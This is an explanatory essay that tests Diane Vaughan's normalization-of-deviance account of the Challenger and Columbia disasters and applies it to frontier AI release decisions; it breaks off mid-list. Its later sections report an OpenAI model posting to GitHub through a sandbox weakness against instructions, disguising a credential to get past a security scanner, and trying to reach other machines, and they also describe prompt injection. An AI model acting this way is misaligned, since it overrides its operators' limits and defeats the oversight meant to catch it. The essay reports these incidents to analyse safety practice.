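# Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster applied to frontier AI developers

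## What caused the Challenger accident, according to Diane Vaughan?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission blamed a failed rubber seal and a flawed decision to launch. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, spent most of the following decade studying the records of that decision. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), an enlarged edition of the book she published in 1996, gives a different explanation. In her view, NASA's managers and engineers had come to regard a known flaw as normal over years of small, well-documented decisions, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She did not think the managers had gambled with the crew's lives.

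Vaughan's explanation may also apply to frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They too repeatedly decide whether a product with known flaws is safe enough to release. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on what Vaughan found at NASA and how AI companies make their release decisions.

### The joint, the seals and the cold

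Two solid rocket boosters helped launch each shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of one slotted into a groove in the rim of the other, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. The second ring was a backup for the first, and putty shielded both from the heat. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, according to the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

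In 1977, before the shuttle first flew, Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of closing. This bending reduced the squeeze on the rings in the first milliseconds after ignition, when it mattered most. Thiokol's engineers thought the effect was minor, but engineers at Marshall disagreed and wrote a series of memos about it. In 1982 Marshall's management accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure had built up. That December it reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, but shuttle flights continued.

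The first damage in flight occurred in November 1981, on the second shuttle mission, when hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch (1.3 mm). That was the only damage inspectors found in the joints between booster cases over the first nine flights, but from early 1984 they found erosion, or soot that had blown past a ring, on more than half of the missions. A safety check was partly to blame. Technicians blew air into each joint before flight to make sure that the rings sealed, and at the higher pressure that NASA adopted in 1984, the air left holes in the putty through which hot gas could later jet onto the rubber. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch, and a test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inch cut away. NASA kept flying on the basis of this margin of about five per cent.

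Two flights then went badly in 1985. In January a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature yet. Soot got past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. In April a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Hot gas eroded 0.171 inch of it, nearly double the supposed maximum, and began to erode the ring behind it. Thiokol's bench tests that year also gave a reason to worry about cold. At 100°F a squeezed O-ring sprang back and stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, when in a real launch it would have only a fraction of a second to recover. At 50°F it had still not recovered when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

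On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Managers at Marshall disputed their reasoning, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers. The air was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A joint in the right booster, whose temperature the Commission put at 31°F, failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the booster's wall.

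### The Commission's explanation

The Presidential Commission called the decision to launch flawed and blamed much of the failure on what senior officials had not been told. In July 1985, after inspecting the ruined nozzle seal, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a formal status for unresolved safety problems. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two officials above Marshall in the launch decision, didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, and nobody told them about the engineers' objection. The Commission thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

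The commission, also called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, was harsher on the people who did know. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'", and it quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the practice to Russian roulette. It also gave a separate chapter of its report to "Pressures on the System". The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Mulloy had imposed constraints and then waived them without Moore's knowledge.

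Most people came to accept one explanation of the accident, which Vaughan (2004) summarises in *Theorizing disaster*, an article retracing her research. According to this explanation, budget cuts had forced NASA to run like a business, and its managers, under extraordinary pressure to keep to the schedule, knowingly took a chance, broke internal rules to launch on time and kept the dispute from their superiors. Vaughan calls this the theory of the "amorally calculating" manager.

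The Commission's report is more mixed than that summary. It listed several flaws, including a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior managers, which is close to what Vaughan later argued. It also concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor the project managers at Marshall seemed to believe that the erosion was critical. If so, they were not knowingly taking a critical risk. Vaughan was therefore mainly arguing against the popular reading of the report and the passages that encouraged it.

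### How Vaughan came to reject it

Vaughan initially believed that the Challenger accident was a case of misconduct by NASA. She had been comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she wanted to add a case from an organisation that was not run for profit. Her definition of misconduct required broken rules, so in the thirteenth month of the project she took the three most controversial violations that the Commission had alleged and checked them against NASA's written procedures. In all three cases, NASA's actions had complied with the procedures.

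She threw out her hypothesis and started again, reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents from the investigation and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She used the Freedom of Information Act to get the engineering risk assessments for all shuttle launches, and she interviewed the main participants. She later told Columbia Magazine that the Commission had not understood the terms NASA's people were using, and so had not understood how they made decisions.

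On video recordings of the hearings, Vaughan watched commissioners grow angry with Mulloy for waiving a launch constraint. She noticed that they used "waive" as a verb meaning something like "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed and recorded document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review and an engineering assessment of the risk. A launch constraint ensured that the extra review took place, but it did not ground the shuttle. On this reading, Mulloy's six waivers were evidence that he had followed procedure.

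The records support Vaughan's account of some waivers better than others. When Marshall reclassified the joint in 1982, the shuttle no longer met a programme rule requiring backups. NASA handled this as Vaughan describes, with officials at two levels approving a written waiver, the last of them on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. The records are less clear about the 1985 waivers. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the constraint, or of any waiver of it, in the briefing documents for the reviews before each flight. It also found that Marshall had not reported the constraint to the next level of management, as NASA required. Under a definition that Marshall had circulated in 1980, a problem remained a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Nobody could have concluded that about O-ring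 erosion. Vaughan is right about what the word meant, but Mulloy may still not have met every requirement attached to it.

Feynman had expressed astonishment at finding the phrases "acceptable risk" and "acceptable erosion" in the engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan noticed that the Commission had pulled only the booster charts, and she found the same words in the charts for other parts of the shuttle. She came across the explanation by chance in the National Archives, in "The Acceptable Risk Process", which two NASA safety officials, J. B. Hammack and M. L. Raines, had written in March 1981, before the first shuttle flight. They acknowledged that the shuttle was experimental and that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything possible. Engineers therefore had to determine before each launch whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and they used the phrase on the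 charts to record that they had done so.

This is her strongest example. It shows that flying with known flaws was official practice across the programme, agreed before anyone had seen O-ring erosion on a flight. It does not show whether the engineering behind any particular decision to accept a flaw was sound. Vaughan calls the outcome a mistake and does not argue that the engineering was sound.

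The Commission's report portrayed managers as having ignored engineers who had warned of danger for years. It cited an October 1977 memo by Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, and said he had judged the joint design "unacceptable". Vaughan found the original memo, in which Ray had written that "no change" in the design was unacceptable and listed changes that would make it acceptable. He later joined the team that made such changes, and before the eve of the launch he agreed with everyone else that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

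Vaughan overstates the error here. The report's chapter on the joint opens by claiming that NASA's engineers judged the design unacceptable, but three pages later it quotes Ray's phrase correctly, including "no change". Ray's views also hardened after 1977. In January 1979 he drafted a memo, signed by his branch chief, that called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the joint "completely unacceptable". Later events still support part of Vaughan's point, because an engineer who had objected that strongly came to accept flying with the joint, which doesn't fit the Commission's picture of good engineers and bad managers.

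Vaughan makes a similar argument about Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who wrote in a July 1985 memo that a seal failure could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". She points out that "catastrophe" was an official grade in NASA's ranking of failures, and that more than 700 other shuttle parts had the same ranking as the boosters. She argues that managers therefore did not read the memo as an alarm. She may well be right about the managers, but Boisjoly seems to have meant more than the official grade, since he also wrote in the memo of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

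Vaughan also explained why the Commission made errors. The president had given it three months. Its members relied on investigators to tell them which documents and witnesses mattered, searched the archive by keyword, and knew from the start that the launch had ended in disaster. Fifteen working engineers had discussed the launch the night before. The Commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify, but none of those in favour.

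Vaughan concluded that the accident was caused by mistake rather than misconduct. She defines misconduct as harm done by people who knowingly break their organisation's rules, and mistake as harm done by people who follow them. The distinction matters because firing the managers cures misconduct, but if the cause was a mistake, their replacements can be expected to repeat it under the same rules and pressures.

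### The three mechanisms

Vaughan explains the normalization of deviance by three mechanisms, each of which works at a different level.

The *production of culture* happens in the working group, which at NASA consisted of the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters. Vaughan found that they repeated a five-step sequence from launch to launch, treating new damage first as a possible danger and then, after analysis, as an acceptable risk. Each safe return became a precedent for the next decision. Nobody had to lower a standard by much on any one occasion, and Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

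The *culture of production* is the wider setting of politics, money and the engineering profession. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget at the outset and made efficiency the measure of success, and engineers learn from their training and their employers to expect tight budgets and deadlines. Trading safety against cost and schedule seemed normal to both managers and engineers. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more of his day on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster at sea, while an eroded O-ring cost it very little.

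*Structural secrecy* is the way an organisation's structure can keep people from understanding a problem even when nobody is hiding it. Everyone around the boosters knew about the damage, but the way NASA divided its work and passed reports upward, above all through the four-tier Flight Readiness Review before each launch, kept people from seeing how serious it was. NASA's outside safety regulators could have helped, but they learned of a problem only if the engineers had already defined it as serious.

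In Vaughan's view, none of these is enough alone. The production of culture describes how the group came to accept more and more erosion, but not why it carried on as the damage mounted. The culture of production explains why it carried on, but the pressures on the programme do not explain why NASA's reviewers, whose job was to catch this kind of drift, missed it. Vaughan uses structural secrecy to explain that. On its own, structural secrecy would explain why a warning got lost, but not why the people closest to the joint had stopped thinking of it as a warning.

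### How a frontier AI model comes to be released

An AI developer goes through a fairly regular series of steps and follows its own rules for most of them. There is no single review that every company must hold.

The company first trains the model, a very large neural network, on text, code and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Staff test it for dangerous capabilities throughout this process. The company publishes the rules for this testing in a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, compared those of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve specify when testing must take place, typically during training, before release and afterwards.

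Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI cannot deploy it unless safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. A model at "Critical" poses an unprecedented kind of threat.

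Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, since a weaker effort would make it look safer than it is. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials of how much it helped novices with work relevant to biological weapons, measured how far it could automate the steps of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Developers may also give pre-release access to external evaluators, who test the company's models or examine its safety practice. All twelve frameworks include some provision for oversight, though METR describes these provisions as intentions. The developer publishes test results in a system card, a safety report released with the model.

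A company's leadership decides whether to release a model, with advice from its safety staff. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the scenarios of harm on which the thresholds are based. In METR's comparison, nine companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The entries for Anthropic describe version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk. Neither requires developers to get an outside body's approval before a release.

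All twelve frameworks also provide for revision. A developer can therefore change the standard as well as measure a model against it, roughly as NASA's booster engineers could with their limit on erosion. The similarity is only structural. Companies have good reasons to update policies about a technology that changes this fast, and the power to move a threshold isn't evidence that anyone has moved one to let a model pass.

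Unlike in a shuttle launch, some of the risk from a new AI model begins before the decision to release it, because employees commonly use the model inside the company first, for example for programming. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. At the High level, it requires security controls during development but the full safeguards only before deployment.

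## How well does her explanation hold up for NASA itself?

Vaughan's account conflicts with the views of several people who knew the Challenger case well. If they are right, her three mechanisms are a poor starting point for understanding AI companies.

### Was NASA gambling?

In 1986, ten years before Vaughan's book, Feynman accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan replies that nobody at NASA was doing so, because analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced the engineers that it was safe to fly.

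Vaughan's explanation answers the accusation that NASA was reckless, but not the criticism of its reasoning. As in Russian roulette, surviving one launch does not make the next one safer, and Vaughan accepts that past success helped persuade the engineers. They also relied on an analysis, but it had already proved wrong in April 1985, when gas eroded an O-ring to nearly twice the supposed maximum depth.

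One of the booster managers later said that once NASA had accepted the risk of erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight" (quoted in Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*). In his view, launching on 28 January meant taking essentially the same risk as on every flight since the first erosion. His account is good evidence for Vaughan's view of what managers believed. It is also a clear example of the reasoning that Feynman attacked, because the risk was the same only if the cold made no difference, which Thiokol's engineers disputed.

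Vaughan's best evidence that NASA's managers were not deliberately gambling is how often the agency postponed launches. It delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. NASA also stopped flying to repair a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, according to Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures*, part of a later collection on the history of spaceflight. An agency indifferent to its crews would hardly have done this. But NASA's staff already regarded those problems as dangerous. The delays show that they would stop for a danger they recognised, but not whether they should have recognised the danger to Challenger. Vaughan seems to be right that the managers were not knowingly gambling, though Feynman also seems to be right that their reasoning was flawed.

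### Culture or power?

Before publishing, Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed at NASA and its contractor. By her account, their corrections were mostly minor, and only Roger Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. Boisjoly, who had argued harder than anyone against the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He felt she had denied his capacity to act. Vaughan reports his objection without rebutting it, and describes her own explanation as deterministic.

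The others' agreement is weaker support than it looks. Some of them were managers whom the public had accused of gambling with seven lives, and her book cleared them of misconduct. None of them could confirm her whole account either. Thirty-four people had joined the teleconference from three sites, and each knew only what happened in their own room and what they heard over the line. NASA and Thiokol never brought them all together afterwards to review the call. Reading the draft also made them wish again that they had acted differently, which suggests that they, like Boisjoly, thought they could have.

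A shared culture also can't explain why the engineers on the call disagreed. They had similar training and had lived through the same history of accepted erosion, yet seven of the fifteen working engineers opposed the launch and others favoured it. Vaughan's theory better explains why the objectors lost. She argues that they kept to the organisation's norms, including its respect for rank, even during a heated dispute. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure".

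Vaughan presents this remark as evidence of a worldview that engineers absorb in training and at work. It could just as well support the sociologist Charles Perrow's objection that she put culture in the place of power. A man too junior to stop a launch doesn't need to share his superiors' beliefs to give way to them. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch, also put more of the blame on managers in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*. The Presidential Commission gave both men some support when it found that NASA had made Thiokol prove that launching was unsafe, instead of demanding proof that it was safe. As Thiokol's customer, NASA was able to reverse the burden of proof in this way.

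Vaughan's explanation includes power. She cites the politicians' budget cuts and draws on a description of engineers as "servants of power", trained to accept their employers' priorities. But in her account, power has its effect years in advance, through budgets and education. Perrow's objection, like McDonald's, is about who could overrule whom.

Her reply is strongest for the years before the teleconference. She found that managers and engineers had decided together to accept the erosion, although she had expected to find that managers bullied engineers into it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the risk assessments that justified earlier flights. Culture therefore seems to better explain how NASA came to accept the damage, while power seems to better explain how the objectors lost on the night before the launch. Giving engineers a veto would have helped that night,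 27 January 1986, but probably not earlier, when they would not have used it.

### Hindsight in the investigation and in the book

The only engineers the Commission called to testify were the seven who had opposed the launch, and Vaughan blames hindsight for this. People who know that something ended badly tend to look for the bad decisions that caused it. So the Commission's investigators recommended witnesses who could explain what had gone wrong, and nearly 60 per cent of the people they interviewed never testified. Hearing from no other engineers reinforced the Commission's picture of good engineers and bad managers.

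Vaughan knew that hindsight could affect her own research too. She told Davies (1996), in the newspaper profile *Risk in the rules*, that interviews after such a public disaster were "going to be distorted by retrospection". She therefore worked first from documents that NASA had produced before the accident, and did not interview the five most important NASA managers until 1992.

These precautions did not remove the problem. Vaughan also relied on about 9,000 pages of interviews that investigators had recorded after the accident, when everyone knew which part had failed. The disaster also shaped the archive, because the Commission had asked NASA for every document about the boosters. She obtained risk assessments for other parts of the shuttle, but she reconstructed the full history of decisions only for the part that failed.

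Even the word "deviance" depends partly on hindsight. According to Vaughan, NASA's people thought their decisions were normal when they made them, and saw them as deviant only after the accident. Still, the design specifications did not allow any O-ring erosion, so the engineers who accepted it were departing from a written standard that existed before the first flight.

Her description of NASA's history as a descent into *poor* judgment is harder to defend. She found the phrase "acceptable risk" on charts throughout the programme, and most of the flaws that NASA accepted never destroyed a shuttle. Some of those decisions were presumably good engineering and others were lucky. Vaughan's method shows how a group came to accept a flaw, but an observer who doesn't know the outcome can't use it to judge whether the group was right.

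### Columbia

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 was the closest thing to a test of Vaughan's theory. At the end of her 1996 book, she had observed that NASA was again short of money and that few of the senior people who had lived through Challenger remained. "History repeats, as economy and production are again priorities," she wrote, and she expected the same pressures to produce another accident.

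On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank and punctured the left wing. Cameras recorded the strike, and worried engineers asked for military satellite images to assess the damage, but NASA's managers refused. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that the managers had concluded, without adequate data, that the strike only meant repairing some tiles after landing. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission. Months before the accident, NASA had downgraded the loss of foam from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item", according to Sedlar and colleagues. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam and discounted it as the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

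Vaughan took little risk in forecasting another accident without giving a date. If each flight has a one in a hundred chance of ending in disaster, a programme has an even chance of losing a shuttle within 69 flights, however well its managers behave. NASA flew 87 missions between its return to flight in 1988 and Columbia's last mission. Vaughan took a greater risk in predicting that the accident would have the same causes as the Challenger disaster.

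The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board acknowledged that NASA had not managed the programme as it had before Challenger, but found that schedule pressure, a "silent" safety programme and too little concern about departures from expected performance had all returned.

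The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent confirmation, because she worked on its staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents. According to the introduction to *NASA Cultures*, she also helped persuade the board to give social causes equal weight with technical ones. The history of foam strikes and the refusal to obtain images are facts that do not depend on her theory, so they are better evidence for it than the board's conclusion.

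Vaughan calls the patterns of information in the Challenger and Columbia cases identical, but she also records that engineers at first treated O-ring erosion as a possible danger, whereas they expected some tile damage even before the first launch and budgeted for it as maintenance. There was no trail of worried memos about the tiles like the one about the O-rings. NASA did downgrade the tile problem later, but most of the normalization seems to have happened at the start. Columbia is therefore good evidence that an organisation can treat a dangerous departure from its specifications as routine, but weaker evidence that it comes to do so in small steps.

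Some evidence covers more than these two flaws. Sedlar and colleagues describe work by Dillon and others, who counted the anomalies NASA reported from mission to mission and found that the number fell in the years before each disaster. Dillon's team thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems, not that engineers had fixed them. Vaughan's theory would predict that, although the count could also have fallen because the shuttle was improving.

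### Why the reforms after 1986 failed

After Challenger, NASA spent 32 months redesigning and requalifying the boosters. It also appointed new directors at three of its centres and moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, so that senior officials would hear about problems. The redesign dealt with the joint, but the organisational changes did not prevent the old habits from returning.

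NASA only partly carried out one of the Presidential Commission's most important recommendations, an independent safety office with "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency. It created the office without that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. The Commission had also asked for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources. Over the decade before Columbia, the shuttle's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power, while NASA kept to a launch schedule driven by the construction of the International Space Station. To save money, NASA also handed some safety oversight to contractors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff throughout the organisation had tolerated the foam problem without sufficient engineering justification, and that the failure of the programme's safety staff to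 speak up had undermined oversight.

This history counts against the theory of the amorally calculating manager, because the pattern came back after NASA replaced many of the people in charge. The history does less to settle the argument between Vaughan and Perrow, since managers with tight budgets and the power to overrule engineers could have produced both accidents. It also doesn't show that a strong safety office would have failed, because NASA never set one up.

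The board recommended filling this gap with an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only the authority could waive technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. At the time of Challenger, the people who decided whether damage to a joint was acceptable also had to keep the boosters flying. The authority would take that decision away from them. This fits Vaughan's diagnosis, because outsiders would not have spent years getting used to the damage. It also fits Perrow's, because they would have the power to refuse.

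### Other industries, and organisations that did not fail

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and fire departments. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on high-risk industries, 14 of them on healthcare, and found similar themes in most sectors, including pressure to produce and no bad consequences when people cut corners. They combined these themes into a model, which they describe as preliminary and untested. Most of the papers contained no new data, and one researcher did all the coding.

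Many of these papers also describe something different from what Vaughan found. Sedlar and colleagues define the normalization of deviance as a gradual loss of sensitivity to risk among people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures. Their examples include clinicians who disconnect monitors before a patient is fully awake, and firefighters who skip safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Vaughan's central claim, however, was that NASA's staff had followed their procedures. The model's seven components also do not include structural secrecy, the third of her mechanisms. The review shows that people in many industries have found her phrase useful, but it does little to confirm her explanation.

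Vaughan chose to study Challenger as an apparent case of misconduct, but she learned of it through the inquiry into the disaster. Much of the later literature also starts from accident reports. A researcher who studies only failures can't tell whether budget pressure, divided work and accepted flaws are just as common in organisations that never have a serious accident. Testing this would require following both kinds of organisation, ideally from before anyone knew which ones would have accidents.

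Some scholars have studied organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents. The political scientist La Porte, in *NASA Cultures*, lists some of their habits, such as checking quality strictly and rewarding people who report errors instead of blaming them. The Columbia board measured NASA against similar principles and found that it fell short. But researchers chose these organisations because they had succeeded, so the comparison has the opposite bias to a study of a disaster.

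Vaughan makes the problem worse by applying her idea widely, to failing marriages, the supervision of foster families and changes in sexual morality. She suggests that the gradual acceptance of anomalies "is part of all change". If so, it must happen in safe organisations as well as dangerous ones, and finding it in an organisation is little help in judging how close that organisation is to an accident.

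## Do AI developers come to accept warning signs they once treated as serious?

The first of Vaughan's three mechanisms is the production of culture. At NASA, the group responsible for the boosters repeatedly found damage, studied it, decided the risk was acceptable and flew again, until the damage no longer looked like a sign of danger. If AI developers are doing the same, incidents that once stopped work will no longer stop it, and companies will have adjusted their written standards to fit what they had already seen.

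### How O-ring erosion became acceptable

In her book, Vaughan found that NASA repeated a five-step sequence from launch to launch: a signal of potential danger, an official act acknowledging that the risk had risen, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch.

NASA went through all five steps in early 1984. After the tenth shuttle flight, in February, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring in a joint between two booster cases, the first damage of this kind since 1981. Marshall officially logged it as a problem. The review relied on Thiokol's calculation that erosion would go no deeper than 0.090 inch, and on a test in which a ring had survived a slightly deeper cut. According to the Presidential Commission, Marshall then recorded that the erosion was no reason to delay later launches. The shuttle flew again in April.

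In Vaughan's account, the first decision to accept a risk matters because it sets a numerical standard. The original design allowed no erosion of the O-rings, but once engineers had a limit, they could compare new damage with it and find that the damage fell within the limit. They no longer had to explain why gas was reaching the O-rings. After a safe flight, the limit became a precedent for later decisions.

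It was reasonable to set a limit by calculation and test, as engineers often do, and a limit is useful if people stop when a measurement exceeds it. In April 1985 gas removed 0.171 inch from a ring in a nozzle joint, which was more than the limit. The ring never sealed, and an engineer could have said that the limit applied only to rings that did, but the safety question was whether the rings would seal. NASA went through the same sequence again, acknowledging the danger with a launch constraint, reviewing the evidence, waiving the constraint and launching. It repeated the waiver for each of the next five flights.

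This is the most convincing part of Vaughan's "incremental descent" because it doesn't depend on hindsight. NASA set its limit before it made the measurement, and when the result was nearly twice that limit, it held extra reviews but kept flying.

### What 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last mission without losing a crew. Suppose that every flight had the same probability *p* of ending in disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. To find the highest risk that this record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

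(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record of 24 safe flights therefore ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk above about 12 per cent per flight. But even if the risk had been one in 25, NASA would have had a better than one in three chance of that record. Another safe flight would only have lowered the upper bound from 11.7 to 11.3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below one in 100 would have taken 299 flights without a loss. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the risk at about one in 100,000.

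Even the figure of 12 per cent holds only if conditions stayed the same, and they did not. NASA had flown only 15 times since it adopted the leak-test pressure that damaged the putty, and 15 safe flights give an upper bound of 18 per cent. The joint that failed on Challenger was also more than 20°F colder than any joint on an earlier launch, so NASA had no record of safe flights with a joint that cold. The flight count could therefore add very little to the engineers' calculation and bench tests.

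People who build AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or running code, may also be placing too much trust in a clean record. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length from an essay by Johann Rehberger that is relevant to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent obeys them. Rehberger argues that models do not follow instructions consistently, yet vendors let model output trigger consequential actions and, over time, drop human checks because "it worked last time". He thinks vendors mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

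The mistake is worse here than it was at NASA because an attacker can choose when to strike. The calculation above assumes a constant risk, but a clean record may only mean that nobody has seriously tried an attack. Rehberger uses Vaughan's idea loosely. He describes people lowering their guard, without the official reviews and numerical limits that were central to her account. Willison summarises the idea as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols, but Vaughan found that NASA had largely followed its protocols.

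### OpenAI's pause and restart

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the closest public match to the five steps at an AI company. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to an unreleased model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a company runs a model, but this one often kept trying.

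In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the workplace messaging service Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked it. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

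OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be "low-severity". It restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had deliberately made the safeguards conservative at first, and was now tuning them to interrupt users less often.

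OpenAI thus documented the signal of danger, its official response, a review of the evidence and the return to use. It said less about how it came to accept the remaining risk, and did not publish who made the decision, how many situations it had rerun, what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught, or how it defined low severity. One action the safeguards missed was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In another case, the model started logging in to other machines assigned to its user and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. Both actions may have been harmless anyway. But if OpenAI rated them as minor because they failed, it was reasoning like the NASA engineers who were reassured by O-rings that had eroded without burning through. OpenAI gave no reasons for its ratings, so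 this is a guess.

The claim that the decision has become a precedent is also a guess. Vaughan's theory requires repetition, with each acceptance making the next one easier, and OpenAI described only one round. Following the five steps once is a sensible way to deal with a fault. OpenAI also changed the model and its safeguards before restoring access, whereas NASA's waivers in 1985 let the shuttle fly with the same joint. The tuning could be the start of a decline or a reasonable correction to an alarm that goes off too often. OpenAI said it was not weakening the safeguards, but it published no figures.

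OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In October 2025 a model that couldn't find the information it needed uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then tried to cite it as a source. In April 2026 an agent put files on the public internet so that other agents could fetch them. Both of these earlier incidents resemble the GitHub posting, although OpenAI called the failures it described in July "novel". Staff may already have been getting used to this behaviour if they saw the October upload at the time and carried on, but if they discovered it only later, the problem was detection.

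OpenAI then tightened its rules, giving two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026): the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

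A company that had grown used to such incidents would have been unlikely to accept that cost. But NASA also responded to its worst O-ring damage by imposing a strict launch constraint, then waived it for six flights. Any exceptions OpenAI makes to the August rules would therefore be better evidence about normalization than the rules themselves.

### The case that AI developers are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are predisposed to drift towards failure, however well-intentioned their staff. They compare Challenger with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. In all three cases, they argue, four mechanisms allowed people to gradually accept warning signs. They say all four are also visible at AI companies, and conclude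 that a company can complete every safety procedure and still be heading for disaster.

The four mechanisms overlap with Vaughan's three but are not the same:

- *Production pressure* covers part of the culture of production. Barkett and colleagues describe it as an incentive to treat safety work as friction. Vaughan thought it went deeper, because NASA's engineers had learned to see trade-offs between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of engineering.
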